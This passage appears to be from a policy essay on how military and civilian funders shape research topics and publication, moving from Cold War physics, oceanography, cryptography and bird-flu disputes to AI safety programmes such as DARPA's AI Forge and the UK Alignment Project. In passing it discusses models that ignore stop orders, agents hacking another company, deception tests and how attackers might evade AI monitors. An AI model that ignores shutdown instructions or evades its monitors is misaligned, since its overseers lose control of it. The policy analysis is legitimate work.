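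Sometimes the sponsor cared more about the apparatus than the findings. The Navy helped pay for a superconducting particle accelerator at Stanford, although most of the physics it was used for had no apparent military use. To run the machine, physicists had to keep large components at the temperature of liquid helium. A Navy official told the Senate that refrigeration on this scale could lead to smaller and more efficient radar.

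The military descriptions may have been more than paperwork for Congress. The Army official who wrote Spicer's statement admitted that Congress had prompted it, but said the Army had chosen projects for the same reasons before the amendment. On the other hand, ARPA's staff wrote similar statements about Edward Feigenbaum's AI research without showing him. Both sides had a reason to slant their accounts, since officials had to persuade Congress that they wasted nothing and professors had to persuade angry students that they were not helping the war.

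The number of applicants is better evidence than either side's account. The Pentagon received between four and ten proposals for each one it accepted, and most were unsolicited. With that many to choose from, officials had no need to pressure professors who lacked interest in a suggested topic, and Glantz and Albers found no cases of it.

Suppose 100 alignment researchers apply for 20 grants. Half want to study why chatbots mislead patients, and half want to study why vision models misidentify vehicles. A defence agency funds 20 of the vehicle projects. Every winner is now studying what they hoped to study, without interference, but the field has gained 20 projects on vehicles and none on patients. New students will join the laboratories that can pay them, so the next 100 proposals will probably lean further toward vehicles.

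Three defence officials interviewed for the study described a similar effect. They said that without the Pentagon, laser physics at Stanford would have had less support, another agency such as NSF would probably have funded different kinds of projects, and theoretical statistics could not have developed in the same areas. The officials had some reason to exaggerate their influence, but admitting it was inconvenient on a campus where students had occupied an electronics laboratory two years earlier.

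Selection differs from the pressure at grant renewals that Benjamin Kuipers described. Both can happen, but selection does not require anyone to act in bad faith, and a researcher cannot avoid contributing to it by refusing to change a proposal.

The Stanford study has a serious gap because it covers the projects that won funding but does not track the ones that were rejected. If NSF had funded most of the rejected proposals, military selection would have changed who paid for which project but had little effect on science as a whole.

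### Forman, Kevles and the missing comparison

In the early Cold War, a physicist whom the military turned down had few other sources of funding. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, summarises figures that his colleague Paul Forman compiled. Funding for basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of it in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though the government had set up the civilian NSF in between. Forman counts the Atomic Energy Commission as defence-related; it was formally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex.

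In a 1987 article, Forman argued that military funding had redirected American physics. He thought physicists had turned toward devices and techniques with military uses, even in work they regarded as basic, and had kept only the illusion that they controlled the direction of their field.

Three years later, Daniel Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics* was much more favourable. Kevles argued that physics had flourished and become more diverse under military patronage, and that particle physicists had prospered along with those who worked on electronics for defence. He also objected to the idea of distortion itself. To call a science distorted, he argued, a historian has to know what the undistorted version would have looked like, and there was no undistorted physics to compare it with because physicists have always depended on somebody's money.

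Kevles was right about the word, but much of Forman's claim survives his objection. Whether physicists would have studied other things with a different funder is a factual question, even if neither version of physics is the true one.

To find out whether the funder changes what researchers study, a historian would want to compare pairs of physicists with similar training and interests, one paid by the Navy and the other by NSF. If their topics diverged over ten years, that would support Forman, while if they stayed similar, that would support Kevles. But when defence-related agencies supply 98% of the money, there are hardly any civilian-funded physicists to compare. The next best evidence would come from rejected proposals, from countries that spent less on weapons, or from what American physicists chose to study once military funding fell after 1969. Gross and his colleagues tracked careers,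 papers and patents through that decline, but not the questions that scientists asked.

Historians have mostly relied on cases instead, many of them from research on lasers. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the fields that supporters of the distortion thesis often cite. Physicists in those fields who worked on military devices also worked on the foundations of their subject. One of them, Marlan Scully, did extensive foundational research, and his basic and applied studies informed each other. This is good evidence against the simple idea that work on devices drives out fundamental questions, but it doesn't show which fundamental questions Scully would have studied if he had never worked on devices.

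By contrast, according to Physics Today, the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that nonlinear optics, the study of how materials respond to very intense light, grew out of the prospect in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The field is now used in everyday civilian products such as green laser pointers. If Wilson is right, then Forman and Kevles could both be right, since the military would have changed the direction of physics and physics would have benefited from the change.

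### What the Navy left out

Research that nobody paid for is much harder to notice than a new field. Oceanography has some of the clearest examples because one funder, the US Navy, dominated the field and had specific needs.

The historian Naomi Oreskes's book *Science on a Mission* is about how Navy funding shaped ocean research. A review by Watkins and Ohnesorge, also titled *Science on a Mission*, describes several of the ways it did so. Sonar worked badly where the sea's temperature changed quickly with depth, so the Navy paid scientists to study that layer of water, which almost everyone else had ignored. The work led to an important model of how deep water circulates, so in this case a military need improved basic science.

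In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin*, a submersible that the Navy had funded, to look for giant animals in the deep sea. The Navy had little interest in marine life. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* explains that the Navy's priorities were the terrain of the sea floor and the water that submarines travelled through.

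That neglect caused problems for physical oceanographers decades later, when they wanted to measure the ocean's warming by sending sound through it. The public wanted to know whether the noise would hurt whales and other marine mammals, and scientists had to investigate this first because earlier funding had almost completely displaced such studies. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that the same neglect had discouraged research on the harm the Navy's own technology did to sea life.

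The oceanography case is the most worrying of the historical cases for AI safety. A defence agency has good reason to study how its AI could fail its operators, but much less reason to study how AI that works as intended could harm outsiders. The comparison is limited because alignment researchers have more funders to choose from than oceanographers did in the 1960s.

Oreskes also gives a reason to be careful with scientists' own accounts. She argues that oceanographers more often "painted their projects white", playing down military motives afterwards, than painted them blue by inventing military uses to get money, which is the common story. Some may have wanted to look trustworthy, and others may have deceived themselves. A survey asking alignment researchers whether defence funding has influenced them would have the same problem.

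### Open and prescribed topics

Some calls for proposals give applicants more freedom to choose what to propose than others. Since 2018 the US Air Force has run two kinds of competition for small companies side by side. In the conventional kind, it asks for something specific, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In the open kind, a company may propose any technology it thinks the Air Force might need.

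*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) used these competitions as a natural experiment. The Air Force reviews both kinds in the same way. Three evaluators score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the companies above a cutoff win. The cutoff depends on how much money is available. Companies just above and just below it are much alike, so the award is the likely reason for any later difference between them. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

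Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 17%. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although conventional awards were worth about $150,000 and open awards about $50,000. It did make a company more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme.

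The freedom to choose a topic seems to matter in itself, apart from any tendency of open competitions to draw better companies. The open competitions did attract younger companies, and more from places like Silicon Valley, but Howell and colleagues found that open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to the conventional competitions. Winning a conventional competition also did lead to more patents when the Air Force worded the topic more loosely. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the success of its own reform, but the comparison relies on scores that other people gave, which leaves little room for wishful thinking.

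The study compares two military programmes, so it cannot show whether military money has a different effect from civilian money. It also covers companies doing applied work, and it did not measure whether their research questions changed. Still, it suggests that the wording of a call for proposals can matter a great deal even when the funder stays the same. If that carries over to universities, DARPA's office-wide call, which lets researchers bring their own ideas, should change what they study less than a fixed list of problems would.

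An open call does not make the work any less military. Anduril, a start-up founded in 2017, got its first federal contract through an open award in 2019. In 2024, the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a new class of combat drone.

### Strategic Computing and the robot medic

DARPA has tried both loose and tight direction in AI. During the agency's first 10 to 15 years in the field, according to the National Academies, its categories were so broad that leading researchers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications. The Strategic Computing Program, which DARPA announced in 1983, was very different. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years and tied the research to three military demonstrations:

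- a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots
- a vehicle that could drive itself, for the Army
- a system to help the Navy manage air battles

The demonstrations were meant to interest the armed services in AI while fundamental research continued alongside them. Computer vision researchers could still study vision, but the vehicle had to navigate terrain, so some vision problems became urgent and others could wait. About 60% of the programme's money went to industry, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

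Budget figures show how far the programme moved the field, and also how easy it is to overstate the shift:

| Federal AI research funding | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44 million | $86 million |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | $12.5 million | $73 million |
| Strategic Computing (budgeted as applied) | $49 million | $115 million |
| Applied share of the total | 58% | 69% |

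Without Strategic Computing, the applied share in 1984 would have been only 22%, so the programme shifted federal AI funding toward applications almost at once. Funding for basic research still nearly doubled. The applied share also rose quickly outside the programme, from 22% to 46%, so other factors contributed to the shift. The National Academies' history describes these budget labels as somewhat arbitrary, though researchers did notice a change in how DARPA dealt with them.

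The programme influenced speech recognition research more subtly, by changing researchers' methods but not their topic. DARPA and the government's standards bureau tested every team's system each year on the same carefully designed tasks. Once a technique did well, every team adopted it, and it soon reached commercial products. Critics thought the tests also narrowed the range of approaches that researchers were willing to try. An alignment funder, military or civilian, could have the same effect if it ranks teams on a shared benchmark.

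Military funders have also paid for research that seems to have little to do with weapons. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer and other universities to study how a robot might tell right from wrong. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, who led the project, gave the example of a robot medic that is carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it comes across a wounded marine. The robot has to decide whether to stop and, if it does, whether it may cause him severe pain to save his life.

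The Navy funded work on this serious question in machine ethics when few other agencies were interested. A civilian agency might have started with a hospital robot and two patients, and much of the reasoning would have been the same. With a military example, however, it is more natural to ask when a robot may depart from its mission than whether it should have accepted the mission in the first place, which the Navy had less reason to ask.

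### Two agendas for AI safety

Unlike early Cold War physics, alignment research now has a sizeable civilian programme to compare with one led by a defence agency. DARPA published the first 15 challenges for AI Forge in June 2026. Its two partners, NSF and CAISI, are civilian, but the challenges are meant to serve national security. The UK AI Security Institute published a research agenda for its Alignment Project in 2025. The table compares the main headings of the DARPA challenges and the UK agenda.

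| Topic | AI Forge | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Helping operators to predict and audit a model's behaviour | Finding out whether a model is deceiving people |
| Control | Keeping agents within bounds without harming the mission | Preventing harm from models that may be misaligned |
| Evaluation | Evidence for certifying and deploying a system | Turning loosely defined alignment problems into measurable tasks |
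| Checking AI that outperforms its supervisors | Judging scientific results beyond human expertise | Proofs about when a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system |
| Poisoned training data | One challenge | No heading |
| Adaptive attackers | One challenge | No heading |
| Groups of agents that an enemy has infiltrated | One challenge | No heading |
| Security of systems that keep learning after deployment | One challenge | No heading |
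| Origins of a system's components | One challenge | No heading |
| Biases of human supervisors | No heading | Cognitive science |
| Incentives for AI systems that act strategically | No heading | Economics and game theory |
| How training shapes what a model learns | No heading | Learning theory |

Military and civilian research topics overlap more than critics of military funding might expect. AI Forge's control topics are steerability, provenance, sandboxing, runtime intervention and predictive evaluation, and most of these would fit a civilian programme. DARPA wants researchers to work on models that learn the wrong goal in training, agents whose goals diverge from their operators', and tests for deception. Each of the 15 challenges opens with a question, and only five of these questions mention a mission or national security. A researcher with a British grant could work on many of the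 other ten as written.

AI Forge and the British agenda differ most clearly in where they expect danger to come from. A third of AI Forge's challenges are about adversarial robustness, and most of those concern an enemy who attacks the system from outside. The British agenda is mainly about the model itself and the people trying to supervise it. It is also organised largely by academic discipline, so an economist or a psychologist can find a familiar heading and work out what to contribute, whereas AI Forge starts from what defence and intelligence agencies want to do.

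Framing can also determine what counts as a solution. AI Forge asks for sandboxes that contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness". A very safe sandbox that greatly slowed the agent would fail that requirement, though a civilian reviewer might consider it a useful first step. Civilian users such as hospitals and banks would not want an agent that slow either.

The challenge on continual learning settles a safety question before the research begins, more plainly than any of the other 14 challenges. These systems keep learning from new data after deployment, which lets an enemy corrupt them gradually. DARPA's report takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. That is a reasonable request from an agency that has already decided the question, but a researcher who suspects that armed forces should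 not field such systems at all could not investigate that under this challenge.

The Alignment Project is not a neutral standard either, because government officials also drew up its agenda and AI companies helped pay for the research. Neither list has a heading for research on why chatbots agree with patients' dangerous ideas. A researcher studying that question could probably fit her project more easily under the British headings on training methods or human supervision, but she would still be adapting it to a funder's list. Kevles's objection applies here too, because there is no undistorted alignment research to compare the two programmes with.

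Published lists are also weak evidence of what scientists will do, because they record what a funder invited. AI Forge does not appear to have announced any awards. Headings can mislead too, as Spicer's two descriptions did. The same method for detecting hidden backdoors in a model could fall under poisoned data at AI Forge and under cryptography at the Alignment Project. Two projects labelled "interpretability" could have almost nothing in common.

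A better test would compare the projects that each programme funds and the resulting papers. It should also include rejected applicants, whom the Stanford study left out. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications in its first round. The funder's choice of topics mattered a great deal if those researchers dropped their ideas or rewrote them to suit DARPA, but little if most of them did the same work with other money.

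## Publication and secrecy

Researchers may be unable to publish their results even when a project was funded exactly as proposed. Whether they can publish usually depends more on the subject of the research and the wording of the award than on who the funder is. Armed forces keep secrets more often than science foundations do, but civilian agencies funded the work in two of the best-known American disputes over publishing university research, about cryptography and bird flu. In both cases, other officials wanted to restrict the work.

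### The cryptography dispute

In the early 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, did most of the research on codes in the United States. University researchers then began to publish strong codes of their own. At Stanford, Martin Hellman and his colleagues developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

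In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, scheduled a symposium that included several papers on the new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn the society that presenting them might break the Arms Export Control Act, under which some cryptography counts as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The society held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that their universities would support them if the government sued. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

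Hellman had already tried to avoid conflict with the NSA. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, NSA staff would not tell him which areas of research to stay out of. A lawyer who advised him thought that publishing would not in itself break federal law, and that the export act was the only tool the government was likely to have.

The government had stronger powers over inventors who applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office forbade him to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and offered no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler.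 The government lifted both orders in 1978 after widespread protests.

The argument over funding had begun in 1975, when an NSF grantee asked whether the NSA alone could legally pay for cryptography research. NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. In May 1977 two NSA officials visited NSF, where a programme officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment. He added that NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

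In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, an early and influential public-key system. The NSA thought that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men contact it about funding. An intelligence agency was offering to take over funding for part of the work that Adleman had asked a civilian agency to support. Adleman objected because he had not applied to the NSA and did not want its money, which might come with limits on publication. The dispute reached the front page of The New York Times that August.

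NSF itself funded Adleman in December 1980, but required him to report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT, where Rivest worked, thought this language conflicted with its own policy and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest's grant came through in September 1981, after MIT and NSF had negotiated new wording.

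Both projects therefore stayed civilian, but Adleman accepted a tighter publication clause than DARPA now puts in its awards for fundamental research. NSF could not classify anything itself and had to refer sensitive results to an agency that could.

### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, a university association, set up a study group in 1980 to look for a compromise, and NSF paid for it. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

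They recommended a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser would choose three. Authors and journals could ignore the outcome.

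Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems in two. It resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through because journals were reviewing the manuscripts at the same time.

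The trial worked well, but under unusually easy conditions. Wallerstein points out that a few dozen researchers wrote fewer than 100 cryptography papers a year, that few of the papers caused difficulty, and that the NSA was expert in the subject because it used codes itself. AI safety is a much larger field, and no agency knows it as thoroughly as the NSA knew cryptography.

Officials also had a reason to want open cryptography research. Businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could damage national security. Public-key methods later protected online banking and shopping, which strengthens that argument.

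### The 1982 report and the 1985 directive

By then, besides worrying about codes, officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to improve its weapons, and the Pentagon had begun telling university microelectronics researchers that it would limit how they shared their results. In January 1982 Inman, now deputy director of the CIA, gave a speech on the tension between science and security. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, recalls that the speech set off a wide discussion. Corson then led a study for the National Academies, funded by the Department of Defense and NSF.

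The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, but that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying research only in rare cases, such as government-supported work that would demonstrably lead to military products soon.

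Between open and classified research the panel saw a small grey area. It would accept limited controls there only if all four of these conditions held:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon turns into applications.
- It has identifiable military uses, or it is dual use and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
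- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly country that is also a source guards it equally well.

Even then, the panel would have given officials 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, and the university would have kept the right to publish.

In September 1985, President Reagan's White House adopted a simpler rule in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as NSDD-189. The directive is the source of the US definition of fundamental research, which excludes product development, industrial design and proprietary research. An agency that wants to control the results of fundamental research must classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before it makes the award. If the research is not classified, the agency may not restrict how researchers carry it out or report it, "except as provided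 in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The directive applies to every federal agency, so fundamental research has the same protection under a Navy grant as under an NSF grant. It also covers applied research, so a project does not lose its protection merely because the Pentagon budgets it as applied research (category 6.2).

### What agencies can still restrict

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that universities had welcomed the directive too soon because it contained a loophole. In practice, there are several ways around the directive.

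**Contract clauses** are the simplest way for research to lose the directive's protection. The directive protects research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, so research no longer qualifies if its contract requires the sponsor to approve every paper. A university can therefore give up the protection by signing a clause that the directive was meant to prevent. A clause that only gives the sponsor an advance copy does much less harm.

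The Department of Defense has limited its own use of such clauses. A memo reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* treats all contracted 6.1 research as fundamental, along with 6.2 research that a university does on campus. The exceptions are rare applied projects that might reveal how a military system performs or how to make a critical defence technology. But a university working as a subcontractor to a company may still face restrictions passed on from the company's own contract.

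**Export rules** are the main example of the statutes the directive leaves in force. Under these rules, a professor who explains a controlled technology to a foreign student in an American laboratory may be exporting it. Fundamental research is normally exempt, but Congress can narrow the exemption. According to COGR, an association of research universities, Congress moved all satellites, including research satellites, out of the Commerce Department's export system. University scientists then faced restrictions on work they had regarded as fundamental, although the directive was still in force.

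Controlled unclassified information is material that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The label replaced a confusing set of older ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* (2004), the government widened controls on such material after the terrorist attacks of 2001. The label should not apply to the results of fundamental research, but it can apply to the data used in it. For example, an alignment researcher who uses a military system's error logs might be allowed to publish her method but not the evidence that it works.

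### Bird flu and the virus-research rules

The H5N1 influenza dispute is the best evidence that civilian funding does not guarantee publication. In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel of experts which questions about bird flu most needed answers. The panel recommended experiments on how the virus might evolve to spread between people, and NIH soon commissioned several. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, two of the projects went to Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both made versions of H5N1 that could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

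In late 2011 the government's biosecurity advisory board read the two papers before publication. It feared that terrorists might copy the experiments or that a virus might escape by accident, and in December it recommended removing key details. Its advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* delayed the papers. The journals agreed in principle to remove the details, as long as the government found a way to share them with scientists who needed them.

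The NSABB changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) record a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NIH accepted the board's recommendations in April, but CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was still using export law to stop Fouchier from submitting his paper. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

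The government had asked for secrecy after the experiments were finished and the researchers had shown the results to other scientists. It then tried to act earlier. On the day the board began its March meeting, NIH issued a policy for research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Aftergood (2012) explains in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* that a review under the policy could end in classification or the loss of funding. Flu researchers had meanwhile begun a voluntary pause on similar experiments that lasted about a year. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing such projects was ready.

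Another suspension began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and promised a new policy within months. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without a policy. The U.S. Government published it on 20 July 2026 as *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The policy bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society, such as by making a biological agent more transmissible or helping it evade a vaccine. If a project only might have such a result, an independent board must review it first. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their own instructions. The 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review system is working. A new version of the ferret experiments would probably be ineligible for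 funding.

The rules on publishing are much milder. If a journal asks about the risks, authors must describe their precautions, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. But a project's risk plan can include warning journals before submission, and universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, says the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research. The government has shifted most of its control from publication to funding. This avoids arguments with journals, but it stops experiments from being done as well as keeping their details from being published.

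### The nuclear classifier

AI developers face a similar problem when a safety test requires dangerous knowledge. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff tested the models in a secure environment for a year, and the two organisations then developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

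Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how Anthropic and the NNSA worked together despite the information each had to keep from the other. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial conversations from examples the agency supplied. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

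The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Anthropic also disclosed that, in use, the classifier had flagged harmless discussions of news from the Middle East. Anthropic promised to share its approach with other leading developers. It does not appear to have published the list of warning signs or the test conversations, and the NNSA kept other information classified.

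The published figures still allow a rough check. Since all the errors were missed harmful conversations, about 73% of the test set must have been harmful. If there were 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 harmless conversations is consistent with a true rate of nearly 4%, which would mean many false alarms for a service with millions of users. Outsiders with the test set could learn much more, such as whether the harmless questions were difficult.

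Heidy Khlaaf argues in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that the classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, and she calls the promise behind it "security theater". The public evidence cannot settle this, because showing that Claude had dangerous information might require publishing it. Critics therefore have to trust the NNSA's judgment or reach their own without it.

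Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone writes it down, even a private citizen with no government funding. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* considers whether this rule could apply to an AI model itself or only to its answers. If a company can filter the answers, perhaps only those would be secret, but a company that releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) loses most of its ability to filter.

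### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House went further in 2026 by keeping the rules for testing private as well as the tests. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to nondisclosure rules.

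Officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. The order had not classified the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

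According to leaked details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, companies would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Nobody outside the process knew which trusted partners would get early access or whether they would include foreign governments.

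Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The decision not to release the framework came weeks after OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a licensing system in all but name. The White House has been more open about a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, which it announced with six AI companies in September.

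The government had a good reason to keep the tests secret, but a poor one for the rules. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed tests of hacking ability could show criminals how to improve their own systems. A definition of "state-of-the-art", or a rule about who may log in to a model under review, would help a hacker very little. Without access to the rules, smaller developers cannot prepare for a review, and researchers cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike. The companies had paid for the models themselves, so no research grant was involved.

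### One project under three awards

Suppose a university team discovers a pattern of activity inside a language model that appears shortly before the model ignores an instruction to stop. The team builds a tool to detect the pattern. The table shows what would usually happen to the results of the same research under three kinds of award.

| | NSF grant | 6.1 grant for fundamental research | Restricted defence contract |
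|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read the results | Anyone, once the team publishes | Anyone, once the team publishes | People the sponsor approves |
| Who may reuse the tool | Anyone, if the university chooses an open licence | Anyone, if the award requires or allows an open licence | The government and those it authorises |
| Who may check the findings | Anyone with access to the same model | Anyone with access to the same model | Reviewers the sponsor approves |

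The NSF grant and the 6.1 grant differ very little. The 6.1 team may face extra vetting, and an embarrassing paper may make its sponsor less receptive to the next proposal, but the team needs no one's permission to publish. Both grants differ much more from the restricted contract. A defence agency could offer either the 6.1 grant or the contract, so knowing only that a project has military funding is not enough to tell how freely its team can publish.

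The restricted contract's one real advantage is access. The sponsor might let the team test its tool on a model that helps choose targets, using classified or otherwise restricted data. A team with an NSF grant would probably have to use a public model and hope that it behaves like the targeting model. Access can bring restrictions to civilian research too, since a company may ask to approve a paper about its private model, regardless of who funds the work.

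Developing the tool under an open grant and testing it on military systems under a separate contract would let researchers publish the method, but might stop them from correcting it. AI Forge's sponsors could divide the work this way, since the programme itself pays only for fundamental research. If the tool worked on public models but failed on the targeting model, the researchers would know that their published method had a serious flaw, and the contract might forbid them to correct it. A hospital could go on trusting the tool for years. A university that accepts both awards should insist on a right to publish a general warning about the method, even if it has to leave out the system that exposed the flaw.

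### Whether some safety results should stay secret

Some safety research produces information that would help an attacker more than a defender. A list of prompts that reliably get a model to plan a cyberattack is close to a set of instructions for an attacker. Publishing a test can also ruin it. Developers may train later models on the questions, deliberately or not, and those models will then score well without being any safer. Both are reasons to keep specific prompts and test questions private, whoever funded the research.

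The argument is weaker for methods. Cryptographers publish the design of a code and keep only the key secret, because outsiders find flaws that the inventors missed. AI developers could similarly publish how a monitor works and withhold the examples they used to test it, which is roughly what Anthropic did. But a good code stays secure even if an enemy knows the design, whereas an attacker who knows exactly what an AI monitor detects may be able to avoid it. Developers therefore have a better reason than cryptographers to withhold some details of the monitors they use.

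The 1982 panel's conditions are useful for testing claims that a whole line of research is too sensitive to publish. AI develops quickly and much of it has military uses, but most interpretability and alignment research fails the condition that the United States be the only source, or that any other sources be friendly countries that protect the information equally well. Researchers in many countries publish on these subjects, and the British Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries. Restricting American papers would delay American hospitals and universities more than it would delay a rival army.

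It is harder to decide when to publish findings that a particular system fails. If researchers discover that a deployed military model can be made to ignore a stop order, an enemy could exploit the details immediately. The owner needs time to fix the problem, so a delay like the 60 days in Adleman's grant is reasonable. But a flaw that comes from how a model was trained may have no quick fix, and the owner can then postpone publication indefinitely by saying it needs more time. A fixed deadline would help, as would an appeal to people the owner did not choose. The cryptographers could appeal to a committee on which the NSA's nominees were a minority. The 2026 order provides no comparable appeal when the NSA's director decides that a model is covered.

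The choice of funder matters most for findings about faults in military AI. The Department of War can classify information itself and may own the system that failed, while NSF has to ask another agency to classify information. A researcher who expects to find such faults therefore has a strong reason to prefer civilian money, but she may need the military's permission to examine the system.

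## Who takes part, who refuses and who is shut out

Some researchers refuse defence funding, while others would take it but cannot meet the government's rules on citizenship, security or foreign ties. A funder can persuade some of those who refuse by offering better terms, but better terms do not make the others eligible.

### Winning scientists back after Vietnam

By the mid-1970s Pentagon officials had noticed that fewer university scientists wanted to work with them. A panel of the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, studied how to revive their interest. In its report, *Fundamental Research in Universities* (1976), the panel blamed the estrangement on opposition to the Vietnam War and said that the Mansfield Amendment and the demand for "relevance" had made matters worse.

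The panel thought the military was losing advice as well as research. Some scientists with military grants had also helped the Pentagon with problems far from their own work, but the number of first-rate scientists willing to do this had fallen, or at least stopped growing. But the Army, Navy and Air Force all told the panel that they had no problems with universities. The panel took this as a reason to give the services' research offices new guidelines before trusting them with a new programme.

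The panel recommended new money rising to $100 million a year, which would roughly double what the department spent on such research in universities. Some would go to about 20 leading scientists for five years each, and some to young professors and people the military had never funded. Applicants would no longer have to show that their own projects were relevant, because officials would make that case for a whole field. The panel also wanted officials to say nothing in public until they had the money, because promising funds and then failing to deliver them would alienate scientists further.

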